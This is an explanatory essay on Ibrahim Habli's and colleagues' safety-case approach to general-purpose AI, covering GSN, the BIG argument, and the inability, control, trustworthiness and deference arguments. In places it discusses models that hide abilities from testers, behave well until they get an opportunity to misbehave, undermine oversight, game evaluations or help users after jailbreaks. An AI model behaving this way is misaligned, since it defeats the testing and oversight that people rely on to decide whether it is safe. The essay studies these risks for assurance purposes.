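# Ibrahim Habli on Safety Cases for Frontier and General-Purpose AI

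## Safety cases and the engineering tradition Habli works in

Ibrahim Habli is Professor of Safety-Critical Systems at the University of York and works on computer systems whose failure could injure people or damage property or the environment. He is research director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10m partnership between the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. He also directs SAINTS, a centre that trains doctoral students in AI safety.

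Habli and his co-authors argue that AI systems built on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) need a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. They hold that nobody can judge safety without knowing the context of use, but that a few model abilities, such as hiding behaviour during testing, are worrying enough that developers should rule them out before they know the context.

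Habli sets out his position in five texts. He is the sole author of only one, *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), a four-page conference paper with an earlier version from March 2024. With John McDermid, the Centre's director, he wrote *AI Safety* (2024), a newsletter article about which harms the field should cover. Around the end of 2024, he and McDermid wrote *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* with Yan Jia. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Richard Hawkins and five York colleagues, is a template for a whole AI safety case. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Shaun Feakins, Habli and Phillip Morgan criticise the safety-case work of AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute.

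Outside these papers Habli has mostly spoken briefly. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025), he called the BIG argument "an actionable position paper", a response to questions the Centre was getting about systems with frontier AI added. The Turing Podcast's *Defining AI safety* (2024) is a 54-minute conversation with him. Official evidence under his own name is hard to find. McDermid, rather than Habli, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee when it heard witnesses on large language models in November 2023.

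### What a safety case contains

The definition of a safety case above follows a UK defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, and each part of it constrains whoever writes the case. A safety case must explain why the test results support its conclusion, not just present them. "Acceptably" means that some risk remains. The claim covers one use in one environment, so a regulator can learn little about a ventilator's safety in a helicopter from a case for the same ventilator in a hospital ward.

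Most safety cases address hazards one at a time. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A corrosive chemical in a plant is the same hazard whether or not the workers wear gloves, but gloves lower the risk. Engineers first try to remove the hazard. If they cannot, according to Feakins and colleagues, they make the harm less likely or less severe, record what they did, and make someone accountable for the remaining risk.

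Engineers often draw the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that links claims, called goals, to the strategy for supporting them, the context in which they hold and the evidence for them. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

The BIG paper includes a medical example small enough to set out this way. Jia, Habli and others worked on a reinforcement-learning system, software that learns a course of action from rewards and penalties, for recommending treatment in sepsis. Part of that treatment is the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A dose that drops suddenly can send the patient's blood pressure dangerously low, and one that jumps can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. In GSN terms the argument would run roughly as follows (the wording is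 a simplification, the numbers are the team's):

| GSN element | Sepsis example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system's recommendations do not expose patients to unacceptable risk from sudden changes in vasopressor dose. |
| Context | Sepsis patients in intensive care. A change is "sudden" above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. |
| Strategy | Show that retraining reduced the hazard, and compare the system with what clinicians did for the same patients. |
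| Evidence | Sudden changes in 170 of 2,160 cases (8%) after retraining, against 756 (35%) before it and 60 (3%) for the clinicians. |

The retraining itself started from the hazard. The team gave the model the relative change in dose as an input and added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Here V_change is the recommended dose minus the previous one. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows steadily beyond that, and λ₂ sets its weight relative to everything else the model is learning. A reader can therefore trace a patient injury to a threshold, and that threshold to a line in the training code.

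The same reader can also object that the retrained system still makes sudden changes nearly three times as often as the clinicians did, and can question whether the clinicians are the right benchmark. In his sole-authored paper, Habli warns against treating clinicians' past performance as the main benchmark for clinical AI, since it may not suit new situations. The example is still useful because its layout shows a critic exactly what to challenge, which a bare statement that the system had passed its tests would not.

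Engineers in this tradition start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until the system leaves service. The York authors call this through-life assurance. In the University of York's *Where next for the AI Opportunities Action Plan?* (January 2025), McDermid contrasted a culture of "design for safety and assurance" with the AI industry's current habit, which he called "build-test-improve".

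### From rules to goals

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The change was part of a wider shift in Britain from prescriptive to goal-based regulation of dangerous industries. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority specifies what an operator must do, and an inspector checks that the operator has done it. In a goal-based system, the operator must instead show, by argument and evidence, that it has achieved an outcome set by the authority.

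Habli and colleagues explain the shift by saying that the people who develop and run a system are best placed to find ways to make it safe, particularly in industries that change so fast that written rules lag behind the state of the art. This reasoning understandably appeals to people thinking about AI.

Other industries followed, usually after a disaster of their own. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The railways did so after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash a year later. Most recently, construction adopted them for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

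Goal-based regulation depends heavily, though, on the regulator's ability to tell a good argument from a poor one, because the operator knows the system best and also has the most to gain from concluding that it is safe. In the same January 2025 piece, McDermid thought that British regulators needed more expertise and resources before they could do this for AI at the pace the government wanted.

### Freedom from unacceptable risk

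Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He builds on older definitions from safety engineering and cites William Lowrance's 1976 book on acceptable risk.

He speaks of the *use* of AI because he regards safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, not of an algorithm alone. He includes in that setting the other software the AI exchanges data with, hardware such as a hospital scanner, the physical surroundings, the people who work with the AI, and social conditions, such as a hospital relying on the technology because it is short of staff. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, for example, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, after its software misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path. Habli and McDermid recount that US investigators nevertheless gave the probable cause as the human operator's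 failure to watch the road. Uber's safety culture and the design of the operator's job, which tests of the classifier alone would have missed, had made the operator more likely to trust the automation too much.

Which harms count is less settled. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with death, injury and damage to property, and more recently with psychological and environmental harm. Habli and McDermid test five possible boundaries against six scenarios. They prefer to keep those harms at the core and include wider ones, such as misinformation, when they help to cause a core harm. So an AI system that spreads fake news and erodes trust in an independent regulator falls within AI safety. A sentencing system that makes racially biased recommendations only "might" do so, because its direct impact is harder to establish. Many people would find that an odd place to draw the line. Habli and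 McDermid do not think such bias unimportant, but they leave open whether safety engineering should expand to cover it or a new profession should take it on.

Safety conventionally covers accidental harm, while security covers malicious harm. Habli and McDermid think AI blurs this distinction, since an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign can cause an ordinary road accident.

The word *unacceptable* is there because complete safety is rarely possible. Habli told a roundtable held by BCS, the British professional body for computing, that safety is not absolute. Somebody must therefore decide how much risk to tolerate, and he does not think engineers can settle this by calculation. He denies that risk, formally likelihood multiplied by severity, is "an objective truth to be discovered and calculated", because the estimate depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality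 of the training data or what users will actually do with the tool. He asks to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. He thinks the people affected should take part in the decision, directly or through representatives they trust, such as regulators, and should see how the benefits and risks fall on different groups. An arrangement in which one group carries the risk and another gets the benefit could be unacceptable even if the total risk were low.

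That is slightly at odds with British practice. The usual UK test is whether risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The organisation answerable for the risk has to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, and that organisation makes the initial judgement. In the sepsis example, a hospital might decide that 8% was as low as it could reasonably go, while patients, if consulted, might have preferred to wait for a better model. A regulator can reconcile the two positions by reviewing the hospital's judgement on the patients' behalf. Where no such regulator exists, Habli's participatory requirement is much harder to meet. For trade-offs, the BIG paper suggests reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit each other, but this method gives nobody the authority to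 decide.

Habli is impatient with talk of AI ending humanity. He hoped, in the University of York's *Meet Professor Ibrahim Habli*, that billionaires and politicians "may eventually get bored of the existential risk narrative". His papers are more measured. In his sole-authored paper, he complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" but also of people who deliberately play down pressing safety concerns. The BIG paper describes research on large-scale risks from frontier models as essential.

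### Do safety cases work?

An operator that needs a safety case to get permission can write one that confirms what it had already decided, then leave it on a shelf. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". Tim Kelly, a frequent co-author of Habli's, was already complaining about safety-case "shelf-ware" in 2008.

The standard British example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss when warning that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little to improve safety. A defender of safety cases can still argue that the method is sound but was applied carelessly to the Nimrod.

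It is harder to say that about the research record. The BIG paper lists several critics, including Nancy Leveson in 2011, David Rinehart and two co-authors in 2017, and Mallory Graydon in 2020, who pointed out that there is no robust evidence for safety cases as a way of regulating. Habli and his colleagues do not dispute this, and they concede that industries adopt safety cases on "face validity", meaning that the method looks as if it ought to work. They cite a 2016 cross-industry review of practice that Habli co-wrote, so the concession is not new.

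One problem is that the evidence would be hard to get. Habli says in the University of York's *Professor Ibrahim Habli* that safety is very hard to measure "because you're measuring the absence of negative impacts". Major accidents are rare, and an industry that has just had one is likely to change its laws, inspections and equipment at about the same time as it introduces safety cases, so it is hard to tell which change caused any later improvement.

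The BIG paper responds that critics should not confuse the safety case with the document. It places the value in a shared way of thinking that keeps people engaged with safety continually and openly, and calls this mindset "arguably its greatest strength". On this view, paperwork without the mindset should be expected to fail, as it did with Nimrod.

This deals with Nimrod better than with Leveson. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the mindset either, and if every failed safety case can be blamed afterwards on the wrong attitude, it is hard to see what would count against the method. A regulator can also demand a document but not a way of thinking. The weakness carries over to AI, because the researchers who proposed safety cases for frontier models in 2024 justified them largely by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Wide use is a reason to take a method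 seriously, but it is weak evidence that the method prevents accidents.

Habli and colleagues say peer-reviewed case studies on real AI systems are urgently needed. In the York interview, Habli also says he hopes that services like the National Health Service will work from safety cases that anyone can read. Publication would let people other than the author and the regulator check the argument, which would make it harder to hide safety that exists only on paper, though it would not prove that the method saves lives.

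## Why context and hazards are hard to define for a general-purpose model

The designers of the sepsis tool knew that it would recommend drug doses to intensive-care clinicians, so they could name a hazard before they retrained it. Developers of a general-purpose AI model lack this starting point, because they build it without a specific final system in mind and leave others to adapt it. Habli and his co-authors think this stops the usual safety analysis at its first step. Engineers cannot estimate risks without knowing the hazards, and they cannot list the hazards without knowing who will use the system, where and for what. The developer often leaves those questions open, and the hospital or firm that could answer them usually cannot examine the model or its training data.

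### What a stated context makes possible

In his sole-authored paper, Habli calls half of this problem under-specificity, the gap between what people want an AI system to do and the specifications its developers work from. His example is a system that reads road signs. If the hazard is misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, an engineer can test the system on foggy images and work out what the car would do after each mistake. She would find it much harder to estimate the likelihood of harm if her brief were only to read signs in all weather. General-purpose models are a more extreme case, and Habli thinks their developers often deliberately avoid stating a purpose.

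The other difficulty is that nobody can fully explain how a large neural network arrives at a particular output. If a model recommends an unsafe medicine, investigators may never discover that the advice came from marketing material in its training data. Habli treats that data as part of the context too, because its biases remain in the model wherever it is used. A hospital may therefore know its patients, staff and equipment well and still not know how often the model will go wrong.

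The BIG paper illustrates how much engineers can do once they know the context. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite carrying a neural network that looks for wildfires and alerts a ground station. Its designers identified two hazards: the emergency services could miss a fire, or they could respond to one that did not exist. To address the first, they required the service to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up. For the second, they capped false alarms at the rate of an existing alert service, an average of 52 a month. These requirements are specific enough for a critic to dispute, for example by asking why it is acceptable for 5% of fires to go unreported.

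The sepsis team addressed its hazard in training by adding a penalty for changes in vasopressor dose above a set limit. Nobody could write that penalty for a language model with no stated use, because a number in its output might be a drug dose, a share price or the date of a battle, and the limit makes sense only for the dose. There is also no group of clinicians to compare the model with.

A developer may know roughly how its customers use the model, and testing the most common uses would help, but even a familiar use can be hard to describe. Habli and colleagues cite a study of how intensive-care staff give drugs through a drip. The written procedure required nurses to have a prescription first. In practice, doctors in an emergency sometimes told them to go ahead and wrote the prescription afterwards. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow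 the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Someone who had read only the procedure would miss this hazard, and the developer of a general-purpose model probably hasn't read the procedure.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two kinds of safety work. In downstream safety, engineers assess a particular system in its context of use. They start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, and work back to causes such as a sticking valve. Upstream safety deals with the general-purpose model itself, before or apart from any particular use. Developers test the model for worrying abilities, have experts attack it to find weaknesses (red teaming), and adjust it in response.

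To show why the downstream work matters, the three authors imagine the same humanoid robot in two places. In a care home it would touch frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers would need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk would probably be maintenance workers, and the most important precaution might be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who examined only the robot would not know which precaution mattered most.

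The car industry has a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. Its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on one such part, a flat motor for electric cars. A manufacturer might fit a motor to every wheel, fit one to the back axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The analyst has to cover every arrangement, which the authors found more complicated than analysing an actual design. A language model is harder to analyse this way because nobody can list all its uses, whereas a motor has only a handful of possible arrangements.

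Test results are also hard to interpret without a context. When McDermid and colleagues were writing, some evaluations found that attackers got past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, while safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. They remark that the models seem a very long way from acceptable, but then ask whether they really are, since that depends on the use. For example, a chatbot being tricked into writing a rude limerick is much less serious than a brake failure.

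Some uses have no deployer to analyse them. A company that adapts a model for planning ships' voyages can write a safety case for a maritime regulator to read, but many people use a language model directly, for whatever they like. McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators take charge of direct uses, such as attempts to influence elections, and advise the regulators of particular industries. This division is awkward in cases such as a patient asking a general chatbot about her medicines, where the use is medical but there is no medical product for a health regulator to inspect.

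### A guided search for deviations

McDermid and colleagues tentatively suggest adapting HAZOP (hazard and operability study) so that upstream knowledge can help downstream. In HAZOP, which comes from the process industries, a team goes through a design with a list of prompt words. For flow through a pipe, the prompts include "omission" (no flow when there should be some), "commission" (flow when there should be none), "too much" and "other than" (the wrong substance). For each prompt, the team asks whether the deviation could happen and what harm might follow.

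AI researchers already have names for some general types of failure. Distributional shift means conditions in use differ from those in the training data. Reward hacking means a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The authors call these "deviation classes" and would use them as prompts when studying each application. Suppose a company has trained a self-driving car in France and wants to sell it in Germany. The team would learn very little from the term "distributional shift" until they asked whether German road signs differ, whether signs that look the same mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size. The car would detect a smaller sign later and have less time to brake.

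The authors call the idea speculative. HAZOP suits a pipe because its designers know what flow they intended, but it is much less clear what a general-purpose model would be deviating from. Someone still has to choose a use before the analysis can begin. There would also be many uses to study, and engineers do most of this analysis by hand, which the authors consider unworkable for general-purpose AI. They suggest using software to inject simulated deviations into models, or using general-purpose AI to do the search. They also warn that models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so an AI doing the search might overlook failures it is prone to itself.

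They also consider working in the opposite direction, deriving the deviation classes from what developers find in red teaming and field tests. This looks more practical, since developers run such tests anyway. It would also ease the problem of access, because a hospital with a usable list of the model's known failures has less need to inspect the model. But the hospital would have to trust the developer to be frank about those failures.

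### Which harms count

Even in a well-defined context, engineers cannot list the hazards until they know which harms they are trying to prevent, and AI researchers do not agree on which harms those are. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain some of the confusion with the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate and repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. People later extended it "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended act.

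Fearnley and Habli start from the safety engineer's usual concern with human health, property and the environment. They find that AI safety has expanded beyond it, horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to emotional wellbeing. They count existential risk as an expansion, even though human extinction would be the largest possible harm to human health, because people who worry about it also have in mind the loss of human control over the future, which is not a physical injury.

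Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening of "safety" is good or bad overall. It has drawn attention to harms that engineers used to overlook, and it gives people writing a safety case a reason to specify which harms the case covers. But it has also caused disputes. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They warn that the word could become useless if everything is a safety issue, but that a strictly traditional meaning would miss real damage. They sensibly advise researchers to state what they mean by the word, but this leaves open which meaning a regulator should enforce.

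Other researchers narrow the scope by size of harm. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024) concentrate on catastrophes, which they define as involving "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues object, using the example of goal misspecification, a well-established hazard in which developers give a system a goal that does not match what they want. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars or when somebody could foresee a certain number of deaths, and who decides.

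This criticism is not quite fair to Clymer and colleagues. Their threshold limits which outcomes a safety case covers, and goal misspecification can be a hazard even if a given case does not cover all its possible effects. The safety case for a dam can reasonably concentrate on the dam bursting. Feakins and colleagues are right, though, that the threshold may leave something out. A fault that does minor harm in one setting could do major harm in another, and a team that records only potential catastrophes may never write it down.

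The sample argument by Feakins and colleagues has a similar limit. The conference version of the paper omits the questions about goal misspecification, but its top goal is still that a frontier system does not lead to "catastrophic impact", such as large-scale and irreversible physical damage. One operating context they suggest is public release through an API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model. The goal and context are placeholders for a developer to fill in, but public release defines a setting much less specifically than a care home does.

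Habli and McDermid prefer to define safety by a fairly narrow core of harms, yet the BIG paper places safety inside an ethical argument whose top claim concerns the fair distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy. Habli also calls it "counterproductive" to consider safety in isolation from fairness. The two views are compatible if the narrow definition determines what counts as a safety harm and the wider argument determines whether the risk is acceptable. One of the BIG paper's examples is a robot that helps people dress at home, with a support team that can monitor the system. Closer monitoring might reveal an injury sooner, but the team might see the person undressed. Loss of privacy is not an injury, so it is not a safety harm under the narrow definition, but it clearly affects how much monitoring is acceptable.

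The fit is not perfect, because Habli and colleagues also treat respect for human autonomy as partly a safety matter. A doctor who cannot overrule an AI system offers little protection against its mistakes. Taken far enough, this reasoning would make most of ethics part of safety again. A team that completes the whole BIG argument need not worry much about the boundary, since a racially biased sentencing tool would have to pass the fairness test whether or not its bias counted as a safety problem. The boundary matters more to a regulator whose legal powers cover only safety.

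### Dangers that travel with the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists outside the safety-case tradition, also think that safety depends on context, but for a different reason. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The email itself could be ordinary, because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker need never show to the model. A developer would therefore have to stop a model from writing any emails to stop it from writing phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners, and that red teaming should give early warning of what attackers have become able to do.

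The problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe is in one way worse than Habli's problem of under-specificity. Stating the intended use and analysing it could in principle solve Habli's problem, but a phisher will ignore any statement of intended use. However, they write mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, which are closer to a safety engineer's usual concerns. They also admit exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

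In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they do not think work on models is useless.

They have a weaker answer to dangers that come from the model's own behaviour. The phishing example works because the user knows something the model does not, which does not help with a model that hides its behaviour during testing or undermines human oversight. Habli and colleagues find both abilities worrying whatever the context. A hospital, a carmaker and a bank using such a model would all have this problem, and each might miss it because the model could behave well in their tests too.

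The same authors say in a footnote that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. To build a biological weapon with a model's help, for example, a person must also want to build one and have the materials. The two statements are compatible because a deceptive model may harm nobody until someone gives it a task that matters, but by then the deployer may already have relied on test results that the deception made worthless.

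## How the BIG argument makes room for capabilities

A hospital that cannot trust its own tests of a model needs evidence from people who have examined the model itself. Habli and six York colleagues included a place for that evidence in the BIG argument, a template that provides the main claims and the links between them. A team using it fills in the system, the hazards and the evidence.

The three words in the name describe how the team should do this. "Balanced" means weighing safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and being open about the trade-offs. "Integrated" means that a reader can trace how the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument connect. In the sepsis tool, for example, a clinical worry about sudden dose changes became a term in the training code. "Grounded" means following long-established safety practice. Habli and colleagues give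 sensitivity to context and precautions in proportion to the risk as examples.

### The four modules

In GSN, authors can package part of an argument as a module and cite it as support elsewhere. The BIG argument has an ethics module at the top, a system module below it, and two model modules at the bottom, one for purpose-built models and one for general-purpose models. The University of York's *The BIG Argument*, a short web summary, lists three older York methods that the template builds on: PRAISE for ethics, SACE for autonomous systems and AMLAS for machine learning. None of these is specific to general-purpose models, and Habli and colleagues adapted the general-purpose module from Clymer and colleagues.

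The ethics module uses the four principles of justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for human autonomy, which come from medical ethics. Justice comes first, and the team must show that benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly, that no group bears only risk, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning such principles into requirements. For the dressing robot, they suggest deriving specific rules from the principles and encoding them in a formal language.

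In the system module, the team claims that the whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, both inside and outside its defined operating context. The evidence includes a hazard analysis and the design features that deal with each hazard. For example, a drone could have a monitor that blocks sudden changes of direction from the AI component that stabilises flight. The team might then need less evidence about the AI component. But a monitor has to recognise bad outputs, and Habli and colleagues point out that this is hard when the outputs come from an image classifier, because the correct answer isn't available in flight for comparison. Free text is probably even harder to check.

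In the purpose-specific module, the team claims that the model meets the safety requirements from the system analysis in the defined environment. The team supports this with tests under realistic conditions and evidence that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. York researchers gradually added haze to test pictures and found that the most accurate classifier in clear conditions was not always the most accurate in haze, so a team that looked only at headline accuracy could pick the wrong model.

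The general-purpose module covers the capabilities of a model such as a large language model, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming. A system argument can use this module directly, or the purpose-specific module can link to it when engineers have adapted a general model for one job. Habli and colleagues make that link optional. This is reasonable because many models, including the sepsis one, aren't built on a general-purpose model, but omitting the link for an adapted language model would be a serious gap.

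The following example is not from the paper. Suppose a hospital adapts a commercial language model to answer ward staff's questions about medicines, and the model looks up the hospital's guidelines before answering.

| Module | Claim in the illustration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients and staff share the benefits and remaining risks fairly, and staff can disagree with the tool. | Consultation with patients and nurses, and error rates for different groups of patients. |
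| System | The tool is sufficiently safe on the ward, including when it fails or gets a question outside its scope. | Hazard analysis, ward trials, and tests of a separate dose limit in the prescribing software. |
| Purpose-specific model | The adapted model gives the dose in the guideline, or admits that it cannot find one. | Tests on typical questions, including ones with misspelt drug names or no patient weight. |
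| General-purpose model | The underlying model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. | The developer's evaluations, outside audits, and tests for whether the model behaves differently under evaluation. |

Suppose a nurse asks for a child's dose and the tool gives the adult one. The hazard is an overdose. Two precautions are a dose limit in the prescribing software and a requirement that the model obtain a child's weight before it answers. If the model can detect a test and follows this requirement more reliably during one, even a thousand good answers in testing would be weak evidence of what will happen on the ward. The dose limit would still work, because it does not depend on the model. A second copy of the same model, used to check the first, might well miss the same mistake.

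### Inside the general-purpose module

The top claim of this module is "GPAI capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes", where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. For each capability, the developer must argue either that it cannot cause such an outcome or that the risk is reduced by control measures, the model's own trustworthy behaviour, or oversight by credible AI advisors.

These options come from the four types of argument in *Safety Cases*, which Clymer and colleagues explain by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant. The developer claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe even without any restrictions, and supports the claim in several steps:

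1. A red team lists ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe.
2. The team designs safe "proxy tasks" that a model would have to manage if it were capable of the real thing. Answering basic questions about bioweapons is one.
3. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of these tasks and shows that it still fails. Without this training, the model might fail only because of poor prompting, or because it was hiding its ability.
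4. The developer argues that the model will not gain the ability after release, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

The last step is the hardest, because no red team can anticipate every tool someone will later attach to the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, meaning that the model should fail even at much easier versions of the tasks.

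A control argument is like saying that the robber is in jail. The model may have the dangerous ability, but restrictions and oversight prevent it or its users from doing harm. A trustworthiness argument is like saying that the robber does not steal. This is hard to show because the model may meet conditions in use that never came up in testing, or may be behaving well while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances. A deference argument is like having the head of the security company vouch for the diamond. AI advisors judge that another AI system is safe, and the developer shows that their judgement is at least as reliable as human experts'.

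Redrawing this in GSN adds less than it might seem, since Clymer and colleagues already used GSN and told developers to specify unacceptable outcomes. Habli and colleagues do insist on separate definitions of "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible AI advisors", each attached to the claim that depends on it. This helps a critic, because two developers could both claim that their models cause no unacceptable outcomes while one counts only mass deaths and the other counts a single fatal overdose. But the template leaves the definitions blank. The more useful addition is the connection to the other three modules, which Clymer and colleagues do not have.

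The AI advisor's role also changes in the translation. For Clymer and colleagues, the advisor is a source of expert evidence. Habli and colleagues list its oversight among the external controls, which makes it more like a guard. An advisor that judges a design well over several weeks might still be too slow to stop a dangerous action, so a developer using the template would need to say which role the advisor has.

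### Ruling out behaviour before the context is known

Habli and colleagues conclude with a compromise, under the heading "Context is Key, but Capability Assurance is Essential". They say developers should ensure with high confidence that their models do not show behaviour such as hiding abilities from testers, without calling that behaviour safe or unsafe. Developers should assess the safety risk as soon as someone has chosen a context.

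Read literally, the footnote saying that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own would make the module's top claim true of every model, since none would cause an unacceptable outcome without help. The claim can be tested only when somebody specifies a user, a motive and some access to the world. Clymer and colleagues do this by considering any realistic setting, including one in which the developer has removed all restrictions. So a developer who tests a model before any context is known is assuming a very unfavourable one.

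Understood this way, the compromise is sound. The developer rules out behaviour that would be dangerous almost anywhere, and the hospital works out the risk on its own wards. There is a practical reason not to call the behaviour "unsafe", because a hospital that heard a model had passed as "safe" might skip its own analysis.

The compromise works less well for abilities that people want. Hardly anyone needs a model that hides its behaviour from testers, but a bank's security team would gladly use one that finds weaknesses in networks. A developer cannot ensure that a model never shows this skill without making it less useful. Habli and colleagues note that researchers rarely define "capability", and they quote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which defines it as the range of tasks a system can perform and how well it can perform them. This definition fits hacking better than deception,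 because whether a model tends to deceive matters at least as much as whether it can.

They also don't put a number on "high confidence". Clymer and colleagues give an example, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during deployment, but nobody can reliably measure such a probability for a model that may be deceptive.

### Particular risks and common causes

Safety engineers already have terms for dangers that do not fit under one hazard. A "particular risk" is a failure with unusually far-reaching consequences. The standard example is a bursting jet engine, whose fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines while the aircraft also loses thrust. A "common cause failure" happens when one problem, such as a flood, makes several parts or safeguards fail together.

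McDermid and colleagues apply these terms to the dangerous capabilities on Google DeepMind's list. They would treat a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself, to help with biological weapons, to automate cyberattacks or to speed up AI research as particular risks, because none of these is a hazard in a specific system. Speeding up AI research could also be a common cause, since it might bring the other three closer. They still think people can tell whether an ability does harm only by looking at its application. For example, a model able to run more copies of itself might use them to search for signs of cancer or to make pictures of cats.

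The BIG paper adopts this reading, which is a good reason to test models upstream, since a single hidden flaw could affect every organisation that uses the model. The comparison with the engine is limited, though, because an aircraft designer can work out roughly where the fragments might go, while a model's developer can't do the same for the effects of a flaw.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that inability arguments can be strong unless the developer fully understands the model, which they consider unrealistic even for simple models with millions of weights. This standard seems too strict. Clymer and colleagues' argument relies on what the model fails to do, and nobody needed to understand every weight in GPT-2, an early and weak language model, to conclude that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The objection is stronger for a model whose capabilities are close to dangerous, because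 a slightly better prompt or tool could make them dangerous.

They are more critical of deference, which they describe as AI guarding AI. Their warning that models trained on the same data share limitations applies here too, and an advisor might be the same model with some extra training. The advisor might also learn to "game" its evaluation. They compare the task to the halting problem, where no single program can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. That comparison is weak, because an advisor only has to be reliable about the system in front of it, not about every possible system. The worry about shared flaws is much stronger, and Clymer and colleagues' requirement that advisors be as credible as human experts does not remove it. A developer's advisors could all agree because they share a blind spot.

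McDermid and colleagues do like another proposal by Clymer and colleagues, that an independent team should write a "risk case" against each safety case and regulators should read both. This would at least give somebody the job of looking for the shared flaw.

### When the ability arrives

To illustrate evidence for the general-purpose module, Habli and colleagues used an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, by the British and American AI safety institutes. The institutes tested the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. The American institute found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past those safeguards, could make the model help with harmful requests. On its own, this result counts against the module's top claim. Habli and colleagues answered that technical safeguards are only one of several layers of protection. That is fair, but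 they did not trace the result to a hazard or a requirement, as they had with the sepsis tool.

More recent tests show how quickly an inability argument can expire. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks until April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. It also became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that this 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. A developer could still have argued then that models were some way from breaking into a well-defended network.

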